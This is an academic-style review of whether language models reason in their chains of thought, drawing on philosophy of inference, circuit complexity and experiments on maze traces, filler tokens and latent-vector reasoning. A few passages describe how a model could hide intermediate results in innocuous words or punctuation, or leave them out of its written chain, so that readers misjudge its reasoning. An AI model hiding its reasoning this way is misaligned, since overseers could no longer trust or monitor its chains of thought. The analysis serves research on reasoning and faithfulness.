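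### One syllogism on four accounts

Suppose a user tells a model that all the paintings in Room 4 are on loan and that a painting called *The Heron* hangs in Room 4, then asks whether *The Heron* is on loan. The model writes three lines and answers "yes":

All the paintings in Room 4 are on loan.

*The Heron* is a painting in Room 4.

So *The Heron* is on loan.

The lines have the form "All A are B; x is A; so x is B", which is valid whatever A, B and x stand for. But the model could have reached its answer in several ways. It might have combined the first two lines. It might have arrived at "yes" while reading the question, and added the lines because worked answers usually include some. Or it might have learned that "yes" tends to follow two premises and a "so", regardless of what the premises are about.

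| Account | What the three lines establish | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Boghossian | That the model wrote a valid argument | It took the first two lines to support the third, and wrote the third because of that |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | That the steps are sentence-like | A built-in logical rule produced the third line from the structure of the first two |
| Shea | Nothing by themselves | The same procedure would work for other rooms, paintings and properties |
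| Buckner | Nothing by themselves | A flexible judgement about the situation produced the answer, and not a memorised response |

On every account, reasoning requires more than the form of an argument. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, distinguishes an inference from an argument. The three lines are an argument even if the model copied them from a textbook. Similarly, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out that three thoughts may come in the order of a valid argument because the thinker has associated them, not because of the logical rule.

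The word "so" presents the first two lines as reasons for the third, but writing it is not enough to make the step an inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a richer kind of inference, in which the thinker is also disposed to think "this, therefore that", but it still requires the underlying transition. Boghossian discusses the related proposal that a person's reasons are whatever the person would cite if asked. He replies that citing a reason may be good evidence that it was the reason but cannot make it the reason, because a reason must have helped to bring about the conclusion at the time. A model's "so" may likewise be good evidence that the first two lines were its reasons, but they were its reasons only if they helped to produce the third.

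### The case against and the case for

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that researchers now use "reasoning" to name a format in which models write out their steps, although the usual definitions refer to thinking logically and systematically. Højer instead describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function κ that takes a context *x*, including everything the model has written so far, and gives a probability for every possible continuation.

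Højer proposes two measures of how closely such a function follows logic. The first compares the model's predictions before and after a change *t* that preserves the logic, such as reordering the premises:

distance between κ(· | *x*) and κ(· | *t*(*x*)) ≤ ε

The second concerns a rule of inference. Whenever *y* follows from *x* by that rule, the model should give *y* a high probability:

κ(*y* | *x*) ≥ 1 − δ

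A perfectly logical model would have ε and δ of zero. If a model gives the conclusion about *The Heron* a probability of 0.97, its δ for that rule is at least 0.03. Højer objects that training only requires a model to match its data, so nothing forces either number to be small. When they are small, the model has learned regularities in the text, which Højer considers statistical inference and not reasoning.

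The criticism of how researchers use the word is fair, but the rest of the argument does not fully support Højer's conclusion. Training does not guarantee a general procedure, but it can produce one, as it did in the transformer that learned to trace variables. The Markov description does not exclude logic either. The next state of any computer with finite memory, including one running a theorem prover, depends only on its current state. Millière and Buckner also warn against treating the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what it does.

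Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, reaches the opposite conclusion using a lower standard. He holds that a system succeeds at general reasoning if it regularly makes reasonably good inferences across many of the subjects people reason about, such as causes, numbers and other people's goals, and does not rely on memorisation alone. He asked ChatGPT what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short, and it replied that the roll would move towards the lower side. He offers this only as an illustration, but he points to extensive testing with similar results.

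Rothschild attributes the success to language itself. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, not much more than 30 seconds of very low-quality video. Text leaves out most of the detail in a scene and keeps what people care about, which makes it feasible to predict what follows. He concludes that natural language is a powerful medium of thought, at least for current AI systems. This fits well with the idea that models reason in their chains of thought but doesn't establish it, because a model that answers the question about the table in a single pass is also working with language and would also count as reasoning by his standard.

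Højer and Rothschild disagree partly about what "reasoning" means. Højer asks whether anything in the model enforces logic, while Rothschild asks whether its conclusions are usually good, so a model could meet Rothschild's standard without meeting Højer's.

### Thinking by association

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang go further than Højer and deny that ChatGPT thinks at all. In Gottlieb and colleagues' summary of Stoljar and Zhang's argument, a thinker must be largely rational, meaning that most of its inferences are correct. But a language model's premises could only be about words, such as how likely the word "bananas" is in a given place, and nothing about actual bananas follows from that. If the model were thinking, it would constantly make terrible inferences, so it is better to say that it is not thinking.

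Millière and Buckner reply that the argument is weaker if models can represent the world and not just text. Gottlieb and colleagues challenge the claim that thinkers must be rational. A teacher who finds an invalid step in a pupil's homework still concludes that the pupil made an inference, though a bad one. So even a thoroughly irrational system would be thinking.

Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that language models, if they think, are neither rational nor irrational, because they think only by association. To test whether a transition between thoughts is associative, they ask what can change it. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk may still feel sick at the smell of it after learning that the real cause was poison, because reasons have no effect on the association. They argue that the same holds for language models. Further training on new text weakens a link by presenting one item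 without the other, and training on human ratings attaches a reward or penalty to a response, but neither gives the model a reason.

Conversation is the difficult case, since a user can give a model evidence and watch its answer change. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this does not look much like associative learning. But they hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights, which don't change during a conversation. On this view, nothing a user types can become a belief, and a thinker cannot act on a reason it doesn't believe.

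If this argument works, it also rules out reasoning through a chain of thought, because writing a step leaves the weights unchanged too. But it leaves out short-lived judgements, which Gottlieb and colleagues count as thoughts alongside standing beliefs. A person adding up a restaurant bill may keep "34 so far" in mind for a few seconds, use it and forget it. A written step could serve the same purpose for a model without changing the weights. Suppose the user adds that *The Heron* moved to Room 7 this morning, and the model stops concluding that it is on loan. Evidence has then changed the model's conclusion, which is how Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum tell inference from association. Gottlieb and colleagues can deny this only by treating the trained network as the whole thinker and the text as something outside it, which defenders of the trajectory dispute.

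### Steps used for what they say

Each line of a person's written proof feeds into the next, but Millière and Buckner doubt that this always holds for the chains of thought that reasoning models write. They cite evidence that a chain's validity can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is correct, and that training on nonsensical chains can even improve performance.

A written step can fail to be part of the reasoning in two ways. First, it may have no effect on the answer. If the model had already computed the answer "yes" while reading the question, changing the line about Room 4 would not change the answer. Second, the step may affect the answer, but not through its content. Suppose any two premises followed by "so" make "yes" more likely. Deleting the lines might then change the answer, but the model would still answer "yes" if the second line placed *The Heron* in Room 7. The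 lines would help cause the answer without supporting it, just as the depressed man's cheerful thought causes the gloomy one without supporting it.

A written step counts as part of the reasoning only if the model uses the step's meaning to reach its answer. In the example, replacing "Room 4" with "Room 7" in the second line should stop the model from answering "yes" if it relies on that line rather than on the user's original statement. Rewording the line as "Room 4 is where *The Heron* hangs" should not change the answer.

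The four accounts all lead to this condition, for different reasons. For Boghossian, a thinker draws a conclusion because of what the premises state. Applying a logical rule requires detecting which name and which property appear in each line. Shea's general procedures must work on whatever content the line supplies, and Buckner's judgements of similarity are about the situation the line describes. Boghossian would require more than this condition, and Rothschild, who looks only at the conclusions, would not require it. A model could also reason within its forward passes without using anything it writes.

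A model can meet the condition and still answer wrongly, because the condition concerns how the model uses a step. If the model miscopies the second line as "Room 7" and then answers that it can't tell whether *The Heron* is on loan, the mistake is evidence that it relied on what it had written.

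## What intermediate tokens add to a model's computing power

A written step is part of the reasoning only if the model uses it, but a model that can find the answer in a single pass does not need to write any steps. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, identifies tasks that a model cannot solve in a single pass once the input is long. To solve such a task, the model has to carry results from one pass to the next in the tokens it writes. This gives the reply to the sceptic a mathematical basis, although part of that basis is an unproved conjecture.

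### Why one pass has limited depth

Some large jobs go faster when many people share the work. A thousand people could search a thousand-page book for a name in the time it takes one person to read a page. Extra people don't speed up a treasure hunt, because each clue gives the location of the next. Researchers use "serial depth" to mean the length of the longest unavoidable series of dependent operations in a task. A hunt with fifty clues has a serial depth of fifty.

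A transformer handles parallel work well because each layer processes all positions at once. But the layers have to run in order. Layer 6 takes as input the vectors that layer 5 produced at the same position and earlier ones, so a result that first appears in layer 5 can affect only higher layers. As He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task*, information in a model with *L* layers therefore moves through at most *L* steps in one pass. A longer prompt adds more positions to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

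The cache of earlier vectors does not remove this limit, because layer 6 still reads only what layer 5 produced at earlier positions. Only a token can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, where the next pass can apply another *L* layers to it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. If a model with 50 layers writes 1,000 tokens, and each pass builds on the previous token, the longest series of dependent steps grows from 50 to about 50,000.

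### Circuits of constant depth

Researchers compare transformers with Boolean circuits to prove which problems a fixed number of layers can solve. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which takes in 0s and 1s and outputs a single 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its one input. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

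The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve at a constant depth, however long the input is. A gate may have any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow as a polynomial in the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, but not as fast as 2ⁿ. The circuit for a longer input can therefore be much wider, but the depth limit stays the same.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that a transformer without intermediate tokens solves only problems in TC⁰. The basic argument replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and joins these circuits together. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the combined circuit is fixed too. The circuit needs majority gates because attention averages over many positions. The result assumes that the number of bits used to store each value in the network grows no faster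 than the logarithm of the text's length, which is enough to represent a position in the text.

TC⁰ includes multiplying or dividing two numbers of any length and adding up a long list of numbers. A wide enough network with a fixed number of layers could therefore compute 47 × 36, or even the product of two fifty-digit numbers, in one pass, so the theory does not explain why a model would need to write out the steps. Bai and colleagues' model did learn to multiply without writing them. When written working improves a model's multiplication, the reason is probably the size of the network or the methods it has learned.

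### How the power grows with the length of the chain

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied what a transformer can compute when it may write tokens before answering. The gain depends on how the number of tokens grows with the input:

| Intermediate tokens | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve |
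|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | About 10 | Little or nothing more |
| About *n* | About 1,000 | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and some others |
| Any polynomial in *n* | 1,000,000 in the case of *n*² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Very short chains add little computing power because few different chains are possible. If each token is a 0 or a 1, ten tokens can form only 1,024 different chains. A wide circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the model would have written. Li and colleagues use this argument to prove that logarithmically many tokens leave a transformer inside TC⁰ if it uses fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. Merrill and Sabharwal prove a looser limit for a different version of the model, and could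 not find a concrete reasoning problem on which such a short chain would help.

A chain as long as the input meaningfully increases a transformer's computing power, because it lets the transformer imitate any finite-state machine. Such a machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. For example, two states are enough to check whether a string contains an even number of 1s. The sets of strings that these machines can recognise are called the regular languages. The transformer imitates a machine by writing down the current state after each symbol, so the next pass has to combine only one state with one symbol.

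With polynomially many tokens, a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, which has a tape it can read and rewrite. The model cannot rewrite its earlier tokens, so it has to reconstruct the tape from a record of the machine's steps. In the method Kolaitis and Sengupta outline, each token records one step, including what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To read the tape at the machine's current location, the model adds up all the moves so far to find that location, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and looks up the symbol it wrote.

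These constructions use somewhat idealised networks. In Merrill and Sabharwal's version, attention divides all its weight equally among the positions it selects, a position cannot attend to itself, and the network can rescale chosen parts of a vector separately. Li and colleagues use numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real models do, and show that each written token can simulate one gate in a circuit. But their theorem allows a different network for each input length, so it does not provide one model that works for all lengths. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with softmax attention, the kind used in practice, can imitate any Turing machine if the chain has no length limit.

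Chain length is a more practical restriction. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can work out whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another with about *n*² intermediate tokens, where *n* is the length of the input. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that could mean a million intermediate tokens, while OpenAI's developer guide describes chains of up to tens of thousands. The theorem for chains of about *n* tokens is therefore the most relevant to current reasoning models.

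### Keeping track of five objects

Suppose five objects stand in a row, in the order A B C D E, and a model receives a long list of instructions for rearranging them. The question is what order they end up in. If the model writes down the result of each instruction, the first four steps might look like this:

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first and second | B A C D E |
| Move the last to the front | E B A C D |
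| Swap the second and fourth | E C A B D |
| Move the last to the front | D E C A B |

Each line depends only on the line above and one instruction, so the four-thousandth line is no harder to write than the fourth. The method is a finite-state machine with one state for each of the 120 possible orders. As in long multiplication, the model could rely on memorised facts in each forward pass.

In one pass, the model has no written lines to use. Counting how often each instruction occurs isn't enough, because order matters. The first two instructions produce E B A C D, but in reverse order they would produce A E B C D. The model could instead combine the instructions in pairs, since two rearrangements in a row amount to a single one. It would combine the first with the second and the third with the fourth at the same time, then combine the results, repeating until one rearrangement is left.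 This takes 2 rounds for 4 instructions and 10 rounds for 1,024. Each doubling of the list adds a round, so a network with a fixed number of layers will have too few for a long enough list.

A method that needs no extra rounds exists for four objects, however long the list is. For five, David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the task is as hard as any in a class called NC¹, which contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A constant-depth method for five objects would therefore give a constant-depth method for every problem in NC¹, which most researchers think is impossible.

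Small trained transformers behave as the theory predicts. Li and colleagues trained some to write down the intermediate orders and others to predict the same orders without being able to read them back, so that both groups got the same information about the task. Only the models that wrote the orders down solved the task well. The others were right about 20% of the time in most settings, no better than guessing among five answers. This suggests that the benefit came from using the written orders and not just from seeing them in training.

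He and colleagues ran similar tests on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements, mostly with four-layer networks. Some tests used only the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, a set known as A₅. Models trained to write the running result solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain before the answer. Models trained without a chain did well on short lists, but their accuracy dropped sharply beyond a certain length, which increased with the number of layers. Models trained to write fewer intermediate results than there were rearrangements also failed.

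### Which parts are proved

The claim that no single pass can solve the five-object task for every list length depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. If they were the same, constant-depth circuits could solve the task, and He and colleagues' theoretical prediction that models without a chain must do no better than chance on A₅ would also fail. Nobody knows whether TC⁰ even differs from the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. So nobody has ruled out that a transformer whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length could solve in one pass everything it can solve with a polynomial number of tokens.

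The conjecture still appears to be open, despite several AI-assisted proofs in neighbouring fields. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (November 2026) calls it the standard conjecture. That same month, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof does not imply the corresponding result for ordinary Boolean circuits or provide a technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

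Under stricter assumptions about precision, however, intermediate tokens provably add power. Real models use 16- or 32-bit numbers, regardless of input length. Li and colleagues prove that if the number of bits is fixed, a transformer without intermediate tokens can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by constant-depth circuits without majority gates. Mathematicians have long known that such circuits cannot determine whether a long string contains an even number of 1s. A transformer with intermediate tokens can do this easily by writing 0 or 1 for each symbol to record whether the count so far is even or odd.

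In 2024, Chen, Peng and Wu proved another limit, which does not depend on any conjecture. A transformer with *L* layers cannot apply *L* functions in succession, each to the result of the one before, unless the length of its vectors grows as a power of the input's length. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite the work among the proofs that chain of thought makes transformers strictly more powerful. The limit applies to transformers that attend only to earlier tokens, as models that generate text do. A similar limit for transformers that attend in both directions would imply new limits on circuits, which would be a technical breakthrough, according to the survey.

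### Dots in place of working

If written tokens help by adding forward passes, meaningless tokens might help too. Wei et al. tried dots, which did not help, but the models had not been trained to use them. He et al. cite Pfau et al. (2024) and Goyal et al. (2024) as showing that filler and pause tokens can reproduce some of the gains from chain of thought.

The theory can explain both results. Suppose a model always writes 300 dots before answering. The software could add all 300 to the prompt and process them together in one pass. The calculation would be the same, so the dots add no serial depth. But they let the model do more work in parallel, because each added position has its own vectors in every layer.

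Some tasks benefit from intermediate tokens even when the tokens are only dots. To find out whether any three numbers in a list of twenty add up to 100, a model has to check 1,140 combinations, but no check depends on the result of another. With 1,140 dots, each dot's position could check one combination, and the final position could look for a match. Without the dots, the network has to do all the checks at the positions of the question itself.

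This also explains how dots could help without taking a model beyond TC⁰. A transformer can solve every problem in TC⁰ only if its vectors get much longer as the input grows. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer whose vectors grow only with the logarithm of the input length solves strictly fewer problems. Extra positions give such a transformer more room for intermediate results, so they can let it solve some of the problems it otherwise couldn't.

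On a serial task, extra tokens alone are not enough. He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the highest accuracy that a constant-depth circuit can reach on it. They prove that replacing a model's chain with text that does not depend on it, such as dots or a repetition of the question, lowers accuracy to the ceiling or below. This holds for any transformer that fits their assumptions, however it was trained. If the conjecture is true, the ceiling on a task like A₅ is chance, so any accuracy above chance on long lists must come from the content of the chain. Open reasoning models given the A₅ task in ordinary words also fell to chance without their chains.

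In the theorem, a filler token is one whose identity does not depend on the model's intermediate results, so tokens that look meaningless may not qualify. For example, a model that can choose between a dot and a comma can form 128 patterns with seven marks, enough to represent any of the 120 orders of five objects. It could then record every intermediate result in a chain that a reader would see only as punctuation.

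A model that does better with a longer chain is therefore not necessarily reasoning from one written step to the next. It may be using the extra positions for parallel work, as it could with dots. To tell the difference, researchers need either a task with a known ceiling or an experiment that changes the chain's content but not its length.

### Depth from extra layers

A model can also gain depth without generating more tokens. A network with more layers can carry out a longer series of operations in one pass, which is why He and colleagues' deeper models handled longer lists. A network can also run the same layers several times before producing a token, feeding the top layer's output back to the bottom layer as a vector. A 20-layer network looped five times has the depth of a 100-layer network but needs only 20 layers' worth of parameters. Some designs also feed a vector back as input in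 place of a token, so that the model can reason without writing words.

A looped network with a fixed number of loops still solves only problems in TC⁰, because its total depth does not change with the input. This limit no longer applies if the number of loops can grow with the input. Combining rearrangements in pairs takes only one more round each time the list of instructions doubles, so a looped network could handle the five-object task with very slow growth in the number of loops. A model that writes every intermediate order needs one step per instruction.

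The same calculation shows that the theorems imply little about inputs of ordinary length. A network with 80 layers that needs two of them for each round of combining pairs has enough depth for 40 rounds, which would cover a list of about a trillion instructions, far longer than any prompt. If a large model makes mistakes on a list of fifty, a lack of layers is not enough to explain them. The model may not have learned the method, or its vectors may be too narrow to carry it out. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* similarly argues that the limit for arbitrarily long inputs does not establish why a model fails on a particular finite one.

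So the argument for looking at the whole trajectory depends on the design of standard transformers, which run their layers once per token. A looped model could do much of a long computation before producing its first word, and its chain of thought would then be a less complete record of that computation.

### What a trained model does with its tokens

Most of these theorems prove that a suitable network exists, so they show what a series of passes can do but not what any particular model does. To prove that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, Merrill and Sabharwal choose the network's parameters by hand. Training might never find those parameters, particularly if it rewards only the final answer and a shortcut works on most of the training problems.

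We can learn more about trained models from the limits on a single pass, because those limits hold whatever the parameters are. If a serial task is too long for a model's layers, the model cannot have computed the answer while reading the question and written its steps afterwards. It could easily have done so in the example of the painting called *The Heron*, because that syllogism is short enough for one pass. He and colleagues prove that if a model's accuracy is above the ceiling, no constant-depth computation can produce chains that closely resemble the model's own. The tokens therefore have to build on one another.

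For most problems that people give to reasoning models, nobody knows whether a model could find the answer in one pass, without intermediate tokens. A competition mathematics problem may have a long solution but also a shortcut that a wide network could use in one pass. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model depends on its written steps for such problems.

A chain also does not have to be readable to supply depth. A model could assign an ordinary word to each of the 120 orders, writing "river" for E C A B D and "candle" for D E C A B. As long as later passes decoded the words correctly, the computation would be as deep and as accurate as before, but a reader who took the words literally would not learn which orders they stood for.

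## The same tokens as stored state and as readable text

A model could use words such as "river" and "candle" to keep track of five objects even if no reader could decode them. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) base a general account of the chain of thought on this difference between using tokens and reading them. They call the symbols that enter the next forward pass "reasoning tokens", and the same symbols as a person understands them in English "reasoning text". In their view, the tokens store the state a computation needs to continue, and the text may or may not describe how the model reached its answer.

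### A whiteboard and a wiped memory

Levy and colleagues imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was on entering the room. In each interval, the person can read the board, think, and add one word. To solve a long problem, the person has to leave results on the board for later. The person might do several sums mentally and write down only the last result, or use abbreviations that no one else would understand.

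The person stands for the network, each interval for a forward pass, and the board for the sequence of tokens. If *S*₀ is the prompt and *S*ₖ is the sequence after *k* passes, then

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ M(*S*ₖ)

Here M is a forward pass together with the selection rule, and ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. Any random number that the selection rule draws counts as part of M's input. The network's weights don't change between passes, so any information carried from one pass to the next must be in *S*ₖ or computable from it.

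Levy and colleagues infer that altering the state will change the later computation. The formula does not guarantee this, because a function can ignore part of its input. The sequence also still contains the question, so a model may be able to recompute a result from it. The framework limits where information can be, but experiments are needed to identify which tokens a model uses.

### Catalan numbers, plain and shifted

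Their main example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which come up in many counting problems and begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. To get the next number, the program multiplies the first by the last, the second by the second-to-last and so on, then adds the products:

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

Each run produces one number and appends it to the list, which the next run takes as input. The list is the program's state, but few people would call 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 an explanation of the next number, 42.

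The list omits all the multiplications and additions, and it doesn't show which ones the program did. Another formula gets 42 from the 14 alone by multiplying it by 3 (the multiplier changes along the sequence), and a program that used it would write the same list. We could tell the two programs apart by changing the 2 in the list to a 3. The first program would then continue with 47 and the second with 42. Levy and colleagues also imagine a program that works out two numbers per run and writes only the second, so its list would read 1, 5, 42 and omit half of the numbers.

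A reader can also misinterpret what the list does contain. Suppose the program adds 10 to every number before writing it and subtracts 10 when reading it back. The list is then 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program subtracts 10 from the last number and correctly reports 42. Someone who took the first five numbers as the actual values and applied the formula would expect 1,002 next.

A written step belongs to the reasoning only if the model uses the step's meaning, but that meaning can differ from the literal one. If we replace the 24 in the shifted list with 25, the program treats the 25 as 15 and continues with 54. The written number therefore affects the result through its content, even though a literal reader would get that content wrong. We locate the reasoning by the content that later passes extract, and judge faithfulness by whether that content matches the ordinary meaning of the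 words.

Working out how a model interprets its own tokens resembles what philosophers call radical interpretation. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes David Lewis's version, in which the task is to use all the physical facts about a man named Karl to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. In the shifted program, reading "24" as 14 makes sense of everything that follows, while the literal reading fails at once. With reasoning models, reading the chain as ordinary English usually makes good sense of it. That favours the literal reading but doesn't prove it, because a chain can be coherent English even if the model never uses its content.

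Levy and colleagues give a reason to expect chain-of-thought tokens to carry their ordinary meanings. Models learn first from large amounts of human text, in which one step usually leads to the next through its meaning. A private code would depart from those patterns and take extra computation to encode and decode. But the same tokens would have to both store the computation and be readable, and the most efficient way to store it may not be readable.

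### Results that stay in the cache

Levy and colleagues call the tokens the sole carrier of information between passes, because the network could rebuild the cached vectors exactly from them.

Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, make the same argument and illustrate it with Bulls and Cows, a game in which one player secretly chooses a five-digit number and scores the other's guesses. In each of five games, ChatGPT's voice mode said it had chosen a number, but its scores began to contradict one another between the fourth and seventh turns. Chance enters the computation only when the selection rule picks a token, so a random choice that never becomes a token does not persist. Writing the number in the conversation would have revealed it. A hidden chain of thought could have stored it, but only if the model wrote the number there and the system kept that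 chain from one turn to the next.

A cached vector can still hold a result that the text does not state. The definition of pi determines its 700th digit, but someone who has the digit written down avoids a long calculation. Similarly, the network may work out an intermediate result while it processes the question, and later passes can retrieve that result from the cache. They can use it only in layers above the one that produced it, so the cache does not supply the serial depth that a token does. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats the cache as the model's state, which each new token updates. This is compatible with treating the tokens as the state, because the tokens determine the cache.

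The cache can hold far more information than the words at the same positions express. *KV-PRM* (2026) assumes that each feature a model represents corresponds to a direction in its vectors, and derives that the cache holds at least about *d* ÷ log *V* times as much information per token as text, where *d* is the number of entries in a vector and *V* is the vocabulary size. For vectors with 4,096 entries and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this ratio is about 240 using base-2 logarithms, though the derivation leaves a constant factor unspecified.

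In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such unwritten results. They trained models to divide a chain of thought into blocks and end each block with a summary. In the training data, blocks averaged about 1,150 tokens and summaries 194. After the summary, later passes cannot attend to the block, but they can attend to the summary's cached vectors, which the network computed while it could still attend to the block. When the researchers recomputed those vectors from the summaries without the blocks, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by 15 percentage points.

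Part of the drop may have come from giving the models vectors unlike those they were trained on. But Kontonis and colleagues could also recover information from the summaries' original vectors that was missing from their text. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) found something similar in models that keep only a sliding window of recent cache entries, where a code from early in the prompt could remain usable after its own entries had been removed.

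This is consistent with the formula, because the full sequence of tokens, including deleted blocks, still determines every vector. It also means that a chain of thought can omit even some of the intermediate results that later passes use.

### Traces of the wrong maze

The shifted list is still about Catalan numbers, but in *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to write steps about a different problem from the one they were given.

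The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. For the intermediate steps, the researchers used traces of A*, a standard search method that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of two distances, the distance from the start and the estimated distance to the goal. Each line of a trace gives a cell, its two distances, and whether the search has just added the cell to its list to explore or finished with it. A* follows exact rules, so a program can check every line of a trace, whereas checking every line of pages of ordinary English is nearly impossible.

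The researchers trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. Some networks learned from correct traces followed by the right path. Others learned from the same mazes and paths, but with the traces shuffled so that each maze came with another maze's trace. As a control, one network learned from paths alone. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes for which each network produced a legal path to the goal.

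| Training text | Trained and tested on loop-free mazes | Trained on loop-free mazes, tested on cave-like ones | Trained and tested on mazes with random walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths alone | 10.0 | 0.1 | – |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| Shuffled traces | 83.3 | 11.7 | 89.1 |

The networks that learned from shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they did as well as the others or better. For the random-wall mazes, the researchers repeated the comparison with new starting weights and separately tried a new shuffle, with similar results. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when they began mixing shuffled traces into the training data, then recovered as the share of shuffled traces approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency in the traces matters more than correctness.

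Reinforcement learning improved the networks' accuracy but did not make their traces more valid. The accuracy of the network with shuffled traces rose from 83.3% to 99.5% on loop-free mazes, while all its traces remained invalid. The accuracy of the network that had learned correct traces of random-wall mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

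A trace of the search through another maze, read literally, contains no results about this one. The traces are also unlikely to have carried a private code before the reinforcement learning, because the shuffle had paired them with mazes at random. They may have helped by providing extra token positions for parallel computation, as dots can. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that intermediate tokens may act like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whatever the words mean.

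The researchers varied the training data but did not edit a trace to see whether the path would change, so the experiment does not establish that networks trained on correct traces ignore them. In 8% of responses from the network trained on correct traces of loop-free mazes, the search followed the rules but the final path was not the one it had found, which is one sign that the connection between trace and path is loose.

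One could object that experiments on small networks trained on irrelevant text show only what is possible, not what ordinary reasoning models do. Valmeekam and colleagues accept much of this objection and claim only that intermediate tokens need not have an interpretable meaning.

Their own test of a larger, pretrained model supports the reply more than they suggest. They trained three versions of Qwen3-8B on 50,000 loop-free mazes, one with correct traces, one with shuffled traces and one with paths alone. The traces were in structured English. All three versions solved at least 98% of new mazes of the same kind. On an unfamiliar type with long corridors, the version trained on paths alone solved 78.2%. Shuffled traces did not improve on that (76.6%), but correct traces raised it to 99.3%.

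Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with their main finding, partly because the version trained on shuffled traces far outperformed the original model, which solved about 1%. But training on paths alone produced the same gain. Correct traces were not always best. On cave-like mazes, the version trained on them solved 53.4%, compared with 61.5% for the version trained on paths alone. The researchers also warn that Qwen3's earlier training may have included maze problems.

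Like this pretrained model, ordinary reasoning models have learned from text whose steps usually have their literal meanings. But they are also like the small networks, because outcome-based reward does not require their steps to keep those meanings.

### Reasoning in vectors

A chain of thought might also work without words. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, a method in which the network feeds its final vector back as the next input without choosing a token. They call each of these vectors a continuous thought. Their training begins with written chains and replaces the steps with vectors one at a time, starting with the first.

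Hao and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and compared it with several controls. One control used the same gradual schedule but put identical pause tokens where the vectors would go. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Method | School word problems | Logic puzzles that require planning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Written steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
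| Continuous thoughts | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Pause tokens, same schedule | 24.1 | 96.6 |

On the word problems, continuous thoughts recovered much of the benefit of written steps and beat the pause tokens by ten points, so the vectors themselves seem to have helped. On the logic puzzles, continuous thoughts far outperformed written steps, but the pause tokens did almost as well, so most of that gain must have come from the training schedule.

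Hao and colleagues propose that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a token commits the model to one. In one puzzle, the model first gave the highest probability, 0.33, to one branch, but after another continuous thought it gave 0.87 to a step on a different branch. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found little sign of parallel search in a related method. When they fed large reasoning models a weighted blend of the most likely tokens, the next prediction was nearly the same as with the most likely token alone. However, those models had not been trained on blends, while Coconut trains a network to use its vectors.

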